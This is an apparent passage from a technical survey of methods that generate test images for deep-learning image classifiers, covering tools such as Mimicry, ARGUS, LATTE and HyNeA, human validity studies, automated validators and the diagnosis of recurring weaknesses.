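| Teddy bears | Diffusion model | 87 | 86 | 87 | 48 | 7 |

On digits, step size mattered more than the choice of generative model. With the autoencoder, the search found images that the classifier got wrong from 4 of 99 seeds at the small step size and from all 99 at the large one, so a tester who saw only the first result might conclude that the classifier was robust.

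The average number of rounds can also mislead, because it counts 250 for every seed that produced no failure. The autoencoder's average of 245 on digits includes 95 such seeds, while its four successful searches took about 136 rounds each.

A search that needs fewer rounds can still take longer. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the diffusion model took about 1.9 seconds to generate an image of a teddy bear, while the adversarial network took 0.02 seconds. With 25 images a round, the diffusion search needed about a quarter as many images as the adversarial network's search at the large step. Generated one at a time, the diffusion search's images would take more than five minutes and the adversarial network's about 14 seconds.

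The diffusion model also has a *guidance scale*, which controls how closely the image follows its written description. Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 when drawing seeds and to 1.4 during the search. The looser setting may therefore explain part of the difference between a seed and the failing image, along with the changes to the latent vector.

### Mixing in the second most likely class

Many attempts with random noise bring an image no closer to being misclassified. If a classifier's second-highest score for a 30 km/h sign is for "80 km/h", adding features of an 80 km/h sign is more likely to cause an error. Mimicry, a tool by Weissl and colleagues, works this way.

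Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network that first converts its random input into an intermediate vector with several layers. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. A program can change one of these layers while leaving the others mostly unchanged.

The tool draws an image of the chosen class and checks that the classifier labels it correctly. It reads the second most likely class from the scores and draws an image of that class too. It then mixes the two intermediate vectors, layer by layer:

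*w*′ = κ · *w*₀ + (1 − κ) · *w*_g

Here *w*₀ belongs to the seed, *w*_g to the image of the second class, and each layer has its own weight κ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.9 for a shape layer and 0.4 for a colour layer would keep most of the 30 km/h sign's shape and take most of the colour from the other sign. An evolutionary algorithm tries many sets of weights and improves the best ones. It scores each set partly by how much it differs from earlier sets, which keeps the search from converging too early.

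The other part of the score measures how evenly the classifier is split between the two leading classes. With *p*₁ as the score of the seed's class and *p*₂ as the score of its rival, the algorithm tries to reduce

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

For the road sign's scores of 0.62 and 0.25, this is 0.37 / 0.87, or about 0.43. For scores of 0.44 and 0.47, it is about 0.03. Swapping these last two scores gives the same value, although the classifier would then label the image correctly. Mimicry looks for images near the decision boundary, which may lie on either side of it, so the number of images it finds is not the number misclassified.

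Mimicry needs the classifier's scores, but not its weights, and a StyleGAN trained on the classifier's training data or similar data. Weissl and colleagues call the method black-box but note that a recent survey would classify it as "data-box" because it depends on the data. A vehicle maker whose supplier does not share the training data would have to collect its own images of road signs to train the StyleGAN.

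The tests of Mimicry used WideResNet-50-2, a large image classifier, trained separately on five image collections. Each search could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions. Mimicry's images were closer to the boundary than SINVAD's on average, especially for complex pictures. They also stayed at the boundary of the class under test more often. On ImageNet photographs, the seed's class was no longer among the classifier's top two predictions in 7% of Mimicry's results and 59% of SINVAD's.

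Mimicry was much slower than SINVAD. Scaled to 15,000 predictions, it took 79 seconds on digits and 413 seconds on ImageNet, while SINVAD took 3 and 8. The ImageNet version of StyleGAN is large, with 158 million adjustable weights. SINVAD's times are short partly because searches ended early. On complex images, its mutations shrank until the program stopped, having used as little of the search budget as its settings allowed.

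### One move towards another class

ARGUS, the generator that Duan and colleagues built in 2025, drops the search. It takes a seed and an image of another class, encodes both and moves part of the way from one latent vector to the other:

*z*′ = λ · *z*_other + (1 − λ) · *z*_seed

If λ is 0.3 and an element is 2 in the seed's vector and 5 in the other, its new value is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9. ARGUS uses an autoencoder with a *codebook*, a fixed list of vectors learned from the training images. The autoencoder replaces each part of the mixed vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, then decodes the result. This keeps the vector close to those the decoder learned to handle. During training, two other networks learn to distinguish mixed examples from originals, one using their latent vectors and the other using the finished images, while the autoencoder learns to make the examples harder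 to distinguish.

ARGUS does not use the classifier until an image is finished. It therefore needs only labels from the classifier, so a tester could use it on the dashboard unit. It can also create all its images in advance and reuse them on the next version of the classifier, whereas a search guided by scores would have to start again.

Duan and colleagues took ten seeds from each image collection and made 30,000 changed images from each seed. The table shows the share of images each classifier mislabelled, taking the seed's class as the correct label. ADAPT is a white-box tool that, as it runs, adjusts which neurons it tries to activate.

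| Classifier | ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | ADAPT | DLFuzz | DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4 (digits) | 23.5% | 45.6% | 18.8% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| LeNet5 (digits) | 20.9% | 43.8% | 19.6% | 8.4% | 14.2% |
| VGG16 (small photographs) | 30.3% | 55.1% | 43.8% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ResNet18 (small photographs) | 29.4% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 38.1% | 61.4% | 14.9% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
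| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 36.6% | 62.8% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 9.3% |

At λ = 0.3, ARGUS came first on every classifier. At λ = 0.1, it fell behind ADAPT and DLFuzz on the small photographs, so the ranking depends partly on the λ that the tester chooses. A λ of 1 would reproduce the image of the other class, and the test would count a perfect classifier's correct label as a failure every time. Values of 0.1 to 0.3 are far from 1, but the same problem can begin well before λ gets there.

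Duan and colleagues also compared ARGUS with DiffChaser, a black-box genetic search, which scored between 1.3% and 10.9%. The score counts how often the generated images mislead the original network, but DiffChaser searches instead for images on which a network and a compressed copy of it disagree.

LATTE, a 2026 tool by the same three researchers, uses a similar codebook autoencoder and also makes a single move. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* calls the images of other classes *anchors*, because each one sets a direction to move from the seed. LATTE picks another class at random and then an image from that class, so every other class is equally likely to supply the anchor. It divides the line from seed to anchor into ten equal parts and, by default, stops after three, which is as far along the line as ARGUS moves with λ = 0.3.

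The number of steps involves the same trade-off as λ. More steps changed more labels, but the gain began to level off after three or four, while the images kept moving away from their seeds, as measured by DINOv2, a separate network for comparing pictures. Beyond five steps, the images got increasingly close to the anchor, so the main experiments used at most five.

Making each image in one move also saves time, because the program can decode and classify a whole batch together. A search needs the classifier's scores before it can choose its next images. On ResNet50, LATTE took 51 seconds to make and test 10,000 images, compared with 72 for SINVAD and 198 for Mimicry. On LeNet-5, the times were 8, 11 and 39 seconds. These times exclude training the generative model.

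LATTE also found the most failures: 6,284 on ResNet50, compared with 5,429 for Mimicry and 815 for SINVAD. On LeNet-5, the counts were 2,875, 2,314 and 298. A failure here is any generated image that the classifier labels differently from its seed. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* describes these label changes as signs of instability rather than definite errors.

The counts are hard to turn into rates because the paper does not specify whether 2,875 is a total or an average per seed. The experiment used 100 seeds and 10,000 images per seed, so LeNet-5 changed its answer on about 29% of the images if 2,875 is an average, or about 0.3% if it is a total. Elsewhere, the paper reports more than 4,300 failures for LeNet-5 at the same setting. The ranking of the three tools is more informative than the absolute numbers.

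### Tuning a network for each test image

HyNeA again uses gradients, and applies them to a diffusion model (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*). It keeps the diffusion model's weights fixed and attaches an *auxiliary network* made from copies of some of the model's layers. The auxiliary network adds small corrections to the diffusion model's intermediate results. The connections between the two start with weights of zero, so the corrections have no effect at first.

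For each test case, HyNeA draws an image from random noise and checks that the classifier recognises the requested class. It then feeds the classifier's output into the auxiliary network and sets a wrong class as the target. After each new image, it computes a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ + ( −*z*_t + log Σ exp(*z*ᵢ) )

The first part is the L2 distance between the pixels of the new image and those of the original, which discourages large changes. In the second part, *z*ᵢ is the classifier's output for class *i* before softmax, and *t* is the target class. This part equals the negative logarithm of the target's softmax score. For example, it falls from 1.39 to 0.76 when the score for "80 km/h" rises from 0.25 to 0.47.

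HyNeA backpropagates the loss and adjusts the auxiliary network's weights to reduce it. It then regenerates the image and repeats these steps until the classifier's label changes. For the next test case, it tunes the auxiliary network afresh. Its developers planned for up to 2,500 adjustments, but it usually needed far fewer.

HyNeA needs the classifier's gradients, and Weissl and colleagues call it a white-box method. The second part of the loss depends on the image only through the classifier's outputs, so the program must backpropagate through the classifier to find out how to change the image. HyNeA adapts ControlNet, which learns from images paired with instructions, but HyNeA needs no examples of the failures it is looking for.

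The *learning rate*, which is the speed of the adjustments, has much the same role as δ and λ in the other tools. With very small values, some test cases took up to 20 minutes. Large values made the search quick but visibly damaged the pictures. Weissl and colleagues chose a range between the two for each task.

They compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with the diffusion version of the genetic search by Maryam and colleagues, which they call GIFTbench. Each tool tried to mislead three ImageNet classifiers: WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and ViT-L-16. It could run the classifier up to about 2,700 times per test case and stopped early if it found a misclassification. The table gives averages per test case.

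| Classifier | Generator | Label changed | Classifier runs | Seconds | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 94 | 858 |
| WideResNet-50 | Mimicry | 82% | 2,498 | 109 | 3,739 |
| WideResNet-50 | GIFTbench | 100% | 700 | 206 | 7,387 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | HyNeA | 100% | 25 | 98 | 864 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | Mimicry | 95% | 2,485 | 110 | 3,720 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | GIFTbench | 100% | 282 | 190 | 2,978 |
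| ViT-L-16 | HyNeA | 100% | 17 | 64 | 561 |
| ViT-L-16 | Mimicry | 90% | 2,529 | 121 | 3,785 |
| ViT-L-16 | GIFTbench | 100% | 318 | 213 | 3,360 |

HyNeA ran the classifier about a hundredth as often as Mimicry but was only 10% to 50% faster, because each of its attempts includes a full run of the diffusion model and a backward pass through all the denoising steps. The backward pass also takes a lot of memory. The standard deviation of HyNeA's times was about as large as their average. Compared with GIFTbench, HyNeA needed 28 times fewer classifier runs on WideResNet-50 but only 11 times fewer on EfficientNetV2-M.

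The comparison is fairer than most because all three tools had the same limit and stopping rule, but GIFTbench supports only two of the ten object types in the test, teddy bears and pizzas. Mimicry also ran with HyNeA's loss instead of its own boundary score, which makes its results comparable but changes what it searches for.

On portraits, where a ResNet50 classifier detects features such as glasses or a smile, Mimicry took 52 seconds per attempt and HyNeA took 221, but Mimicry changed the targeted prediction in only 1% of cases and HyNeA changed it in all of them. Mimicry had no suitable target images because its generative model could not generate a face with a requested feature.

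### Why failure counts are hard to compare

These tools stop searching at different points, so their failure counts are not equivalent, however well their speeds are compared. The table lists the stopping rules from each tool's main experiment.

| Generator | Budget | When it stops | What the experiment counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search of Maryam and colleagues | 250 rounds of 25 images per seed | At the first wrong label | Seeds that led to a failure |
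| Mimicry | 15,000 predictions per search | When the budget runs out | Closeness to the decision boundary |
| ARGUS | 30,000 images per seed | After the last image | Images with a changed label |
| LATTE | 10,000 images per seed | After the last image | Images with a changed label |
| HyNeA | About 2,700 classifier runs per test case | At the first changed label | Test cases that led to a changed label |

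A generator that stops at the first failure can report at most one per seed. Suppose such a tool finds a failure from each of 100 seeds, using 25 queries per seed, for a total of 100 failures from 2,500 queries. Another tool makes 10,000 images from each of the same seeds, and the classifier mislabels 30% of the images from each seed, so the tool reports 300,000 failures from a million queries. Assuming the labels are right, both tools show that every seed has a failing neighbour, but the first uses one four-hundredth of the queries. The second gives the developer many more images, though thousands of them may be minor variations on the same mistake.

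The number of failures found also depends on the seeds. In the teddy bear experiment, the search succeeded from every usable seed with both the autoencoder and the adversarial network, but it found 14 failures with one and 85 with the other, entirely because the classifier recognised different numbers of the original pictures.

Run times are also hard to compare across papers. On digits, Mimicry took about 24 times as long as SINVAD in the tests by Weissl and colleagues, but about 3.5 times as long in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. The two experiments used different classifiers and computers, and SINVAD's early stopping affected the first experiment.

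The definition of failure can also change within a single paper. LATTE's second experiment dropped the seed's label and counted an image as a failure when two classifiers disagreed on it. Out of 10,000 pictures of clothing, LATTE found 4,726 such images and SINVAD found 676. As with DeepXplore, a disagreement doesn't show which classifier is wrong.

A useful comparison would use the same classifier, seeds and number of queries for each method, then report how many seeds had led to a failure by each point in the search. It would also account for the strength of the changes, because a larger δ, λ or number of steps usually produces more reported failures, and some of the extra images may no longer show the seed's class. In the HyNeA experiments, people judged that HyNeA's images kept their class far more often than Mimicry's or GIFTbench's did, which can't be seen from the misclassification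 rates alone.

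## Whether a reported failure is a real one

Generators give each image its seed's label, which may no longer be correct, so someone has to check each reported failure. In the two largest such checks, people confirmed between 4% and 100% of the misclassified images as real failures, depending on the generator and the kind of picture.

### Validity, label preservation and realism

An image is *valid* if a knowledgeable person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. It *preserves its label* if that label is the same as the seed image's. It is *realistic* if it looks like something a camera could have recorded. An image can have some of these properties without the others, though testers often treat them as the same.

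When Riccio and Tonella applied DeepJanus to photographs of house numbers, it reduced each 5 to a black-and-white drawing that looks nothing like a photograph. People recognised a digit in 46 of these drawings, which made them valid, but only four still showed a 5.

A generated image can be realistic without being a valid test input. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, from their work with SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for faults in power-grid equipment. The company adds artificial snow to photographs taken in South Korea to find out how the software would cope with a Canadian winter. In one image, the snow is so dense that even an expert could not spot a fault. A real blizzard could produce the same picture, but nobody could tell from it whether the software's answer was right.

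Label preservation is harder to define on its own. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some handwritten digits almost completely white. A 5 altered this way has not become another digit, so in a sense it keeps its label, but people can no longer read it. Human studies avoid this problem by counting a label as preserved only when the assessors recognise it.

The most misleading images are valid and realistic but no longer match their label. SINVAD, which searches an autoencoder's latent space, started from an image of a house number 5 and produced a convincing house number 1. A classifier that labels the new image "1" is right, but the generator reports a failure because the expected label is still "5".

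An image that no longer matches its seed's label can still show a real failure. If the 5 has become a 1 and the classifier outputs "7", the output is wrong. The human studies count only label-preserving images as real failures, so their totals may be somewhat low.

### Five generators, 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran the first large check of whether generated images keep their labels. They used DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and a method by Dunn and colleagues that changes activations inside a generative adversarial network. Each generator had to produce 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images of pizza, for a classifier trained on ImageNet.

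The researchers recruited 220 assessors through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two assessors labelled each image as a digit or "not a handwritten digit" (or "not a house number"). For pizza images, they chose between "pizza", the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Each survey included one question with an obvious answer, and the researchers accepted responses only from people who got it right.

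An image counted as valid if both assessors picked one of the task's classes, and as invalid if both rejected it. The researchers discarded images on which one assessor picked a class and the other did not. The table shows what remained of each generator's 100 house-number images.

| Generator | Assessors agreed on validity | Valid | Valid and still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 68 | 52 | 41 |
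| DLFuzz | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| Method of Dunn and colleagues | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| SINVAD | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 76 | 46 | 4 |

DeepXplore produced almost seven times as many real failures as SINVAD, yet a tester who checked only validity would have preferred SINVAD. Of SINVAD's 74 images, 67 (90%) were valid, compared with 77% of DeepXplore's, but only 9% of SINVAD's valid images kept their label.

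On handwritten digits, the same count gives 98 real failures for DLFuzz, 89 for DeepJanus, 69 for DeepXplore, 56 for SINVAD and 50 for the method of Dunn and colleagues. DeepJanus drops from 89 to 4 on house numbers because the curves it uses represent pen strokes well but photographs badly. DLFuzz adds faint noise, which rarely turns one handwritten digit into another. But house numbers are small, blurred photographs, and assessors read half of DLFuzz's valid house-number images as something other than a 5.

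Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly because it lets latent values leave the range observed in training. Of its 20 pizza images, the assessors agreed on only ten, found six of those valid and recognised five as pizza. The method of Dunn and colleagues limits its latent values, and all 20 of its pizza images were valid and still showed pizza. But it failed to preserve about half its labels on both kinds of digit, so limiting the latent values is not enough to preserve an image's label.

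All these results come from one digit and one food. Fives may be unusually easy to turn into other digits, and 20 pizzas are too few to rank generators that differ by one or two images.

### From 87 reports to 12 failures

Maryam and colleagues repeated the check with 364 assessors and a single genetic search method, so that mainly the generative model varied. Two people again judged each image. For some of the searches, the table shows the counts from 100 attempted seeds through to images that were valid and kept their label. "Small" and "large" refer to the starting strength of the random changes.

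| Images | Generative model | Step | Usable seeds | Misclassified | Valid | Valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Diffusion model | Large | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits | Autoencoder | Large | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| House numbers | Diffusion model | Small | 95 | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| House numbers | Diffusion model | Large | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion model | Small | 87 | 86 | 79 | 39 |
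| Pizzas | Diffusion model | Small | 73 | 71 | 70 | 65 |

With the diffusion model and large steps, people judged 35 of the 87 misclassified digits valid, and 12 of those still showed the right digit, so about one in seven reported failures was confirmed. For pizzas with small steps, the search produced misclassified images from 71 of its 73 usable seeds. People judged 70 of those 71 images valid and 65 to be pizza, so 92% of the reported failures were confirmed.

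The diffusion model was trained on colour photographs before the researchers adapted it to grey digits, which may explain some of the invalid digit images. It does not explain the results for teddy bears. The teddy bear images were valid nearly as often as the pizza images, but half of the valid ones no longer showed a teddy bear. A tester therefore cannot assume that the confirmation rate for one class applies to another, even with the same classifier and generator.

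Larger steps sometimes produced more reported failures but fewer real ones. On house numbers, a larger step raised the number of misclassified images from the diffusion search from 66 to 95, but confirmed failures fell from 15 to 4. With the autoencoder on handwritten digits, however, the larger step raised confirmed failures from 2 to 36. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps made images less valid overall.

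Maryam and colleagues' validity percentages are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's, because the two studies treat disagreements differently. Maryam and colleagues describe disputed images as excluded, but they divide by all misclassified images, so a disputed image lowers the percentage as much as an invalid one does. For example, they count 35 of the diffusion model's 87 misclassified digits as valid, which gives 40%. By the same calculation, SINVAD's house numbers would be 67% valid instead of 90%.

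Neither way of treating disputed images is wrong, but they measure different things. Dividing by all reports gives the share that a tester can use without further checking. Dropping disputed images gives the share of valid images among the clear cases, which can look high when there are few clear cases. A tester can avoid the choice by publishing the number of disputed images, or by asking a third person to settle the disputes.

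### Generators that keep more labels

Weissl and colleagues had people rate ImageNet pictures generated by HyNeA and two earlier tools. They asked whether each picture contained the requested object, with "unsure" as an option, and how realistic it looked from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to 0 to 1.

| Generator | Label preserved | Realism | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
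| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead over both tools is statistically significant, but the study was small. Eleven people rated one batch of pictures and nine rated the other. Each batch contained ten pictures from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and only two from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's scores depend on four pictures. The raters also disagreed a good deal, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

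The question also differed from those in the earlier studies. People who are asked "Is there a hen in this picture?" may say yes to a shape they would not have called a hen unprompted. This would raise the scores of all three tools, so it affects the scores more than the tools' ranking.

Testers can also make an existing generator more cautious. StyleGAN, the model behind Mimicry, allows *truncation*, which moves each latent vector towards the average one:

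*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

Here *w* is the image's latent vector, *w̄* is the average vector, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. If an element is 6 in the image's vector and 2 in the average, a ψ of 0.6 moves it to 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. A ψ of 1 leaves the vector unchanged. Lower values give more typical images, which people recognise more easily but which look more alike.

For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer and showed them to two assessors, who settled disagreements by discussion. On handwritten digits, the assessors accepted 11 of 25 images (44%) without truncation, 20 (80%) at ψ = 0.6 and 17 (68%) at ψ = 0.5. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, they accepted 52%, 68% and 64% at the same settings. On clothing images, they accepted 92% even without truncation. The drop from 80% to 68% on digits is a difference of three images,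 so the best value of ψ is uncertain.

For each image, the assessors answered only the question "Is this image a valid example of this class?" A "yes" confirms that the reported failure is real. A "no" could mean that the image was unreadable or that it showed another class, so the results cannot show which of these problems truncation reduces.

Truncation reduced variety. On digits, the average difference between accepted images, measured with a neural network trained to compare pictures, fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers ψ only as far as each seed needs. It kept the variety, at 0.252, and needed 161 seeds to produce 15 accepted digits, compared with 455 seeds for 20 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10 it barely helped, producing 13 accepted images from 255 seeds, compared with 13 from 275 without truncation.

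### Validators based on reconstruction error

Programs called validators try to reject invalid images automatically. Two well-known ones, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

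The two programs set the limit differently. SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error on every training image and fits a gamma distribution to the errors. The tester chooses the share of normal images that SelfOracle may wrongly reject, and the distribution gives the matching limit. At 1%, SelfOracle would reject about 600 of the 60,000 training digits in MNIST. Riccio and Tonella set the share to 0.01%, or about six digits.

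DAIV comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel, from which the program calculates how probable the original image is. To set the limit, the tester needs a second collection of images that are certainly invalid, such as clothing for a digit classifier. DAIV tries many limits and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

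F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If "valid" is the positive class, precision is the share of accepted images that are valid, and recall is the share of valid images that the program accepts. DAIV reached an F-measure, which combines the two, of 0.99 when separating handwritten digits from clothing, but invalid generated images are usually harder to reject than pictures of clothing.

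Dola and colleagues used DAIV, a validator that relies on a generative model, to check images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, and found 42% of them invalid on average. The results depended on which generative model DAIV used. With an autoencoder, it rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three classifiers and under 1% for a fourth. When they used PixelCNN++ instead, which estimates an image's probability directly, DAIV rejected all of the digits.

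People accept nearly all such digits. Riccio and Tonella found that the two validators agreed with the human assessors on 78% of images on average. The table shows some of the worst disagreements, using only images on which both assessors agreed.

| Images | Valid ones that DAIV accepted | Valid ones that SelfOracle accepted | Invalid ones that DAIV accepted | Invalid ones that SelfOracle accepted |
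|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 10 of 75 | 15 of 75 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 40 of 99 | 99 of 99 | none to judge | none to judge |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| SINVAD, pizzas | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

On DeepXplore's digits, both validators rejected images that people read easily and accepted unreadable ones. Every training digit has a pure black background, so an autoencoder rebuilds a digit on a grey background badly. An almost blank image is easy to rebuild, which may be why the validators accepted the unreadable ones.

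On ImageNet pictures they had the opposite problem and accepted every image. Their average accuracy was still 87%, because most of the images were valid. ImageNet contains so many textures and shapes that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost anything, including a jumble of familiar textures that shows no recognisable object. Riccio and Tonella had used photographs of celebrities as DAIV's invalid collection, but the autoencoder rebuilt many of those well too, so no limit could separate valid images from invalid ones well.

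DAIV and SelfOracle also don't check whether an image still matches its label. Both accepted all of SINVAD's house numbers, including the 5 that had become a 1, because a convincing 1 resembles the training images as closely as a convincing 5 does. A tester who filters reports with either validator still has to check what each remaining image shows.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested four automated validators and measured accuracies from 49% to 77%. The validators based on distance generally did better than those based on reconstruction error.

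A validator can also guide the search instead of filtering its results. Dola and colleagues added DAIV's probability estimate to the quantities that DeepXplore tries to increase, which cut the average time per valid image from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. They also used DAIV to decide which of those images were valid, so the gain for a human tester is unknown.

### Sharing the checking between people and a program

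HiL-TV, Ghobari and colleagues' system, compares each changed image with its original using 13 measures, including reconstruction error. Some, such as the average squared difference, compare pixels, and others compare the outputs of trained networks. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns from these measures to predict whether a person would accept the change. People judge the images that the system cannot classify confidently.

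HiL-TV starts with some pairs that people have already labelled. It trains its classifier on them, applies it to the rest and keeps every verdict whose confidence is above a limit the user sets. It then shows a person a random sample of the remaining pairs, retrains on everything labelled so far and repeats these steps until no pairs remain.

HiL-TV was correct on 97% of pairs on average, with the same amount of human labelling as two validators that each use a single measure. Part of the gain came from using many measures, and asking people questions during the process raised accuracy by a further 7.5% on average.

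How much human checking HiL-TV saves depends on the images. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024) reports that HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people checked 20% of the power-grid images, but people had to check 50% of a public collection based on CIFAR-10 to reach the same accuracy. For 98% accuracy, the shares rose to 40% and 70%. With 1,000 power-grid images, a company could check 200 and accept about 40 wrong verdicts, or check 400 and accept about 20, which is about ten more checks for each error removed.

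HiL-TV has an advantage over DAIV and SelfOracle because it compares the image with its original, and people can train it to reject changes that alter the class. However, its tests used artificial weather and similar effects, which seldom turn one object into another. Its thirteen general similarity measures may not catch an image of a 5 that has become a 1 in the same style.

### Images with no single correct label

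Some images have more than one defensible label, and further checking will not show that only one is right. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines them using *P*(*c* | *x*), the probability that image *x* belongs to class *c*. An image is *truly ambiguous* if this probability is above zero for more than one class, and invalid if it is zero for every class. An image is mislabelled if the probability is above zero for at least one class but zero for the label it was given.

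A handwritten 4 whose top is almost closed might have a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9". This image would not be valid under the stricter definition, which requires a person to assign one label confidently. Testers who discard such images for this reason lose some clear errors, as MuL2 does in its conflict regions.

Ambiguity belongs to the image and the task, whereas a decision boundary belongs to one classifier. An image on the boundary may be perfectly clear to people. Weiss and colleagues looked for ambiguous digits among the 10,000 in the MNIST test set by calculating the entropy of a classifier's softmax scores:

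*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has the whole score and highest when all classes score equally. Of the 300 images with the highest entropy, 18 were judged possibly ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly were. The other 282 were either unreadable or ordinary digits whose scores the classifier needlessly spread across several classes.

Because generators such as Mimicry aim for the classifier's decision boundary, they can return a mix of clear, ambiguous and meaningless images. The clear ones are the most informative. If the images between two classes are all ambiguous, a good classifier's boundary should run through them. If the boundary instead runs through clear images of one class, the classifier mislabels the clear images that lie between the boundary and the ambiguous ones, and these are real failures.

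Two assessors per image are too few to detect ambiguity. Suppose half of all people read an image as a 5 and half as a 6. Two assessors chosen at random will both say "5" a quarter of the time, making the image a label-preserving failure, and both say "6" just as often, making it a lost label. If 70% of people see a 5, both assessors will see a 5 with probability 0.7², or 49%. With ten assessors, a tester could at least tell an even split from near-unanimity.

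Ambiguous images are still useful for testing *supervisors*, programs that flag inputs a classifier is likely to get wrong. Weiss and colleagues built a generator called AmbiGuess, which makes images between two classes and gives them class probabilities instead of a single label. They compared 16 supervisors on these images and on invalid, unfamiliar and adversarial ones. The supervisors that were best at spotting ambiguous images did worse on the other kinds, and vice versa.

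The right response also differs. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan does not contain enough information to decide, the system can report a probability, and the patient can choose whether to have more tests. If the patient has an implant of a kind rare in the training data, a human expert can label the scan correctly. If someone submits a picture that is not an ultrasound scan, the system should reject it.

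## From single failures to recurring weaknesses

A confirmed failing input shows that the classifier is wrong about one image. It does not show a *weakness*, which means that the classifier fails unusually often on images of that kind. Suppose a sign classifier reads one dark, tilted 30 sign as an 80. If it misreads 10% of dark, tilted 30 signs and only 1% of other 30 signs, it has a weakness. The *cause* is whatever in the classifier or its training produces the failures. It may be a training set without dark pictures, but the two failure rates do not show that.

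### Why there is no faulty line to find

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a failure to a line of code. If a program charges a customer twice, the programmer can step through it, find the line that adds the price again, delete it and check that the error is gone.

*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) traces some failures of neural networks to the program code, the framework it runs on, or the training data. In one example, a developer could not work out why her program misbehaved. The faults were in two lines that set the loss function and the metrics. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes DEFault, which diagnoses faults from the source code and measurements taken during training. It identified the category of fault with 92.2% accuracy and could trace faults to settings such as the learning rate.

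These tools are little help when the code is correct but the trained classifier still mistakes flies on flowers for bees. The same code runs for every image, and each answer depends on millions of weights together, so there is usually no single line or weight to correct.

Researchers therefore look for a description of the failing images instead. Many call a weakness an *error slice*, which *LADDER* (2024) defines as a part of a class with a much higher error rate than the class as a whole. For example, one classifier for collapsed lungs does worse on patients without chest tubes. A developer can use the description to decide which images to collect or avoid, but not to learn how the weights produce the error.

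### Generating images to test a description

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, test such descriptions on newly generated images. They examined a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using Imagen to turn text into images and Flamingo to write captions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate many images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
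2. Collect the misclassified images and sort them by the wrong label. Within each label, cluster the images that produce similar activations inside a pretrained network.
3. Caption the images in a cluster, split the captions into sentences, and combine the sentences that best fit the whole cluster. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.
4. Generate new images from that caption and measure the failure rate on them.
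5. Shorten the caption by testing each sentence separately and dropping adjectives. For flies, this left "it is on a flower".

Let *y* be the correct class, *z* the added description and *N*(*x*), as before, the classifier's label. The procedure looks for a *z* that satisfies

P(*N*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *y*, *z*) > P(*N*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *y*)

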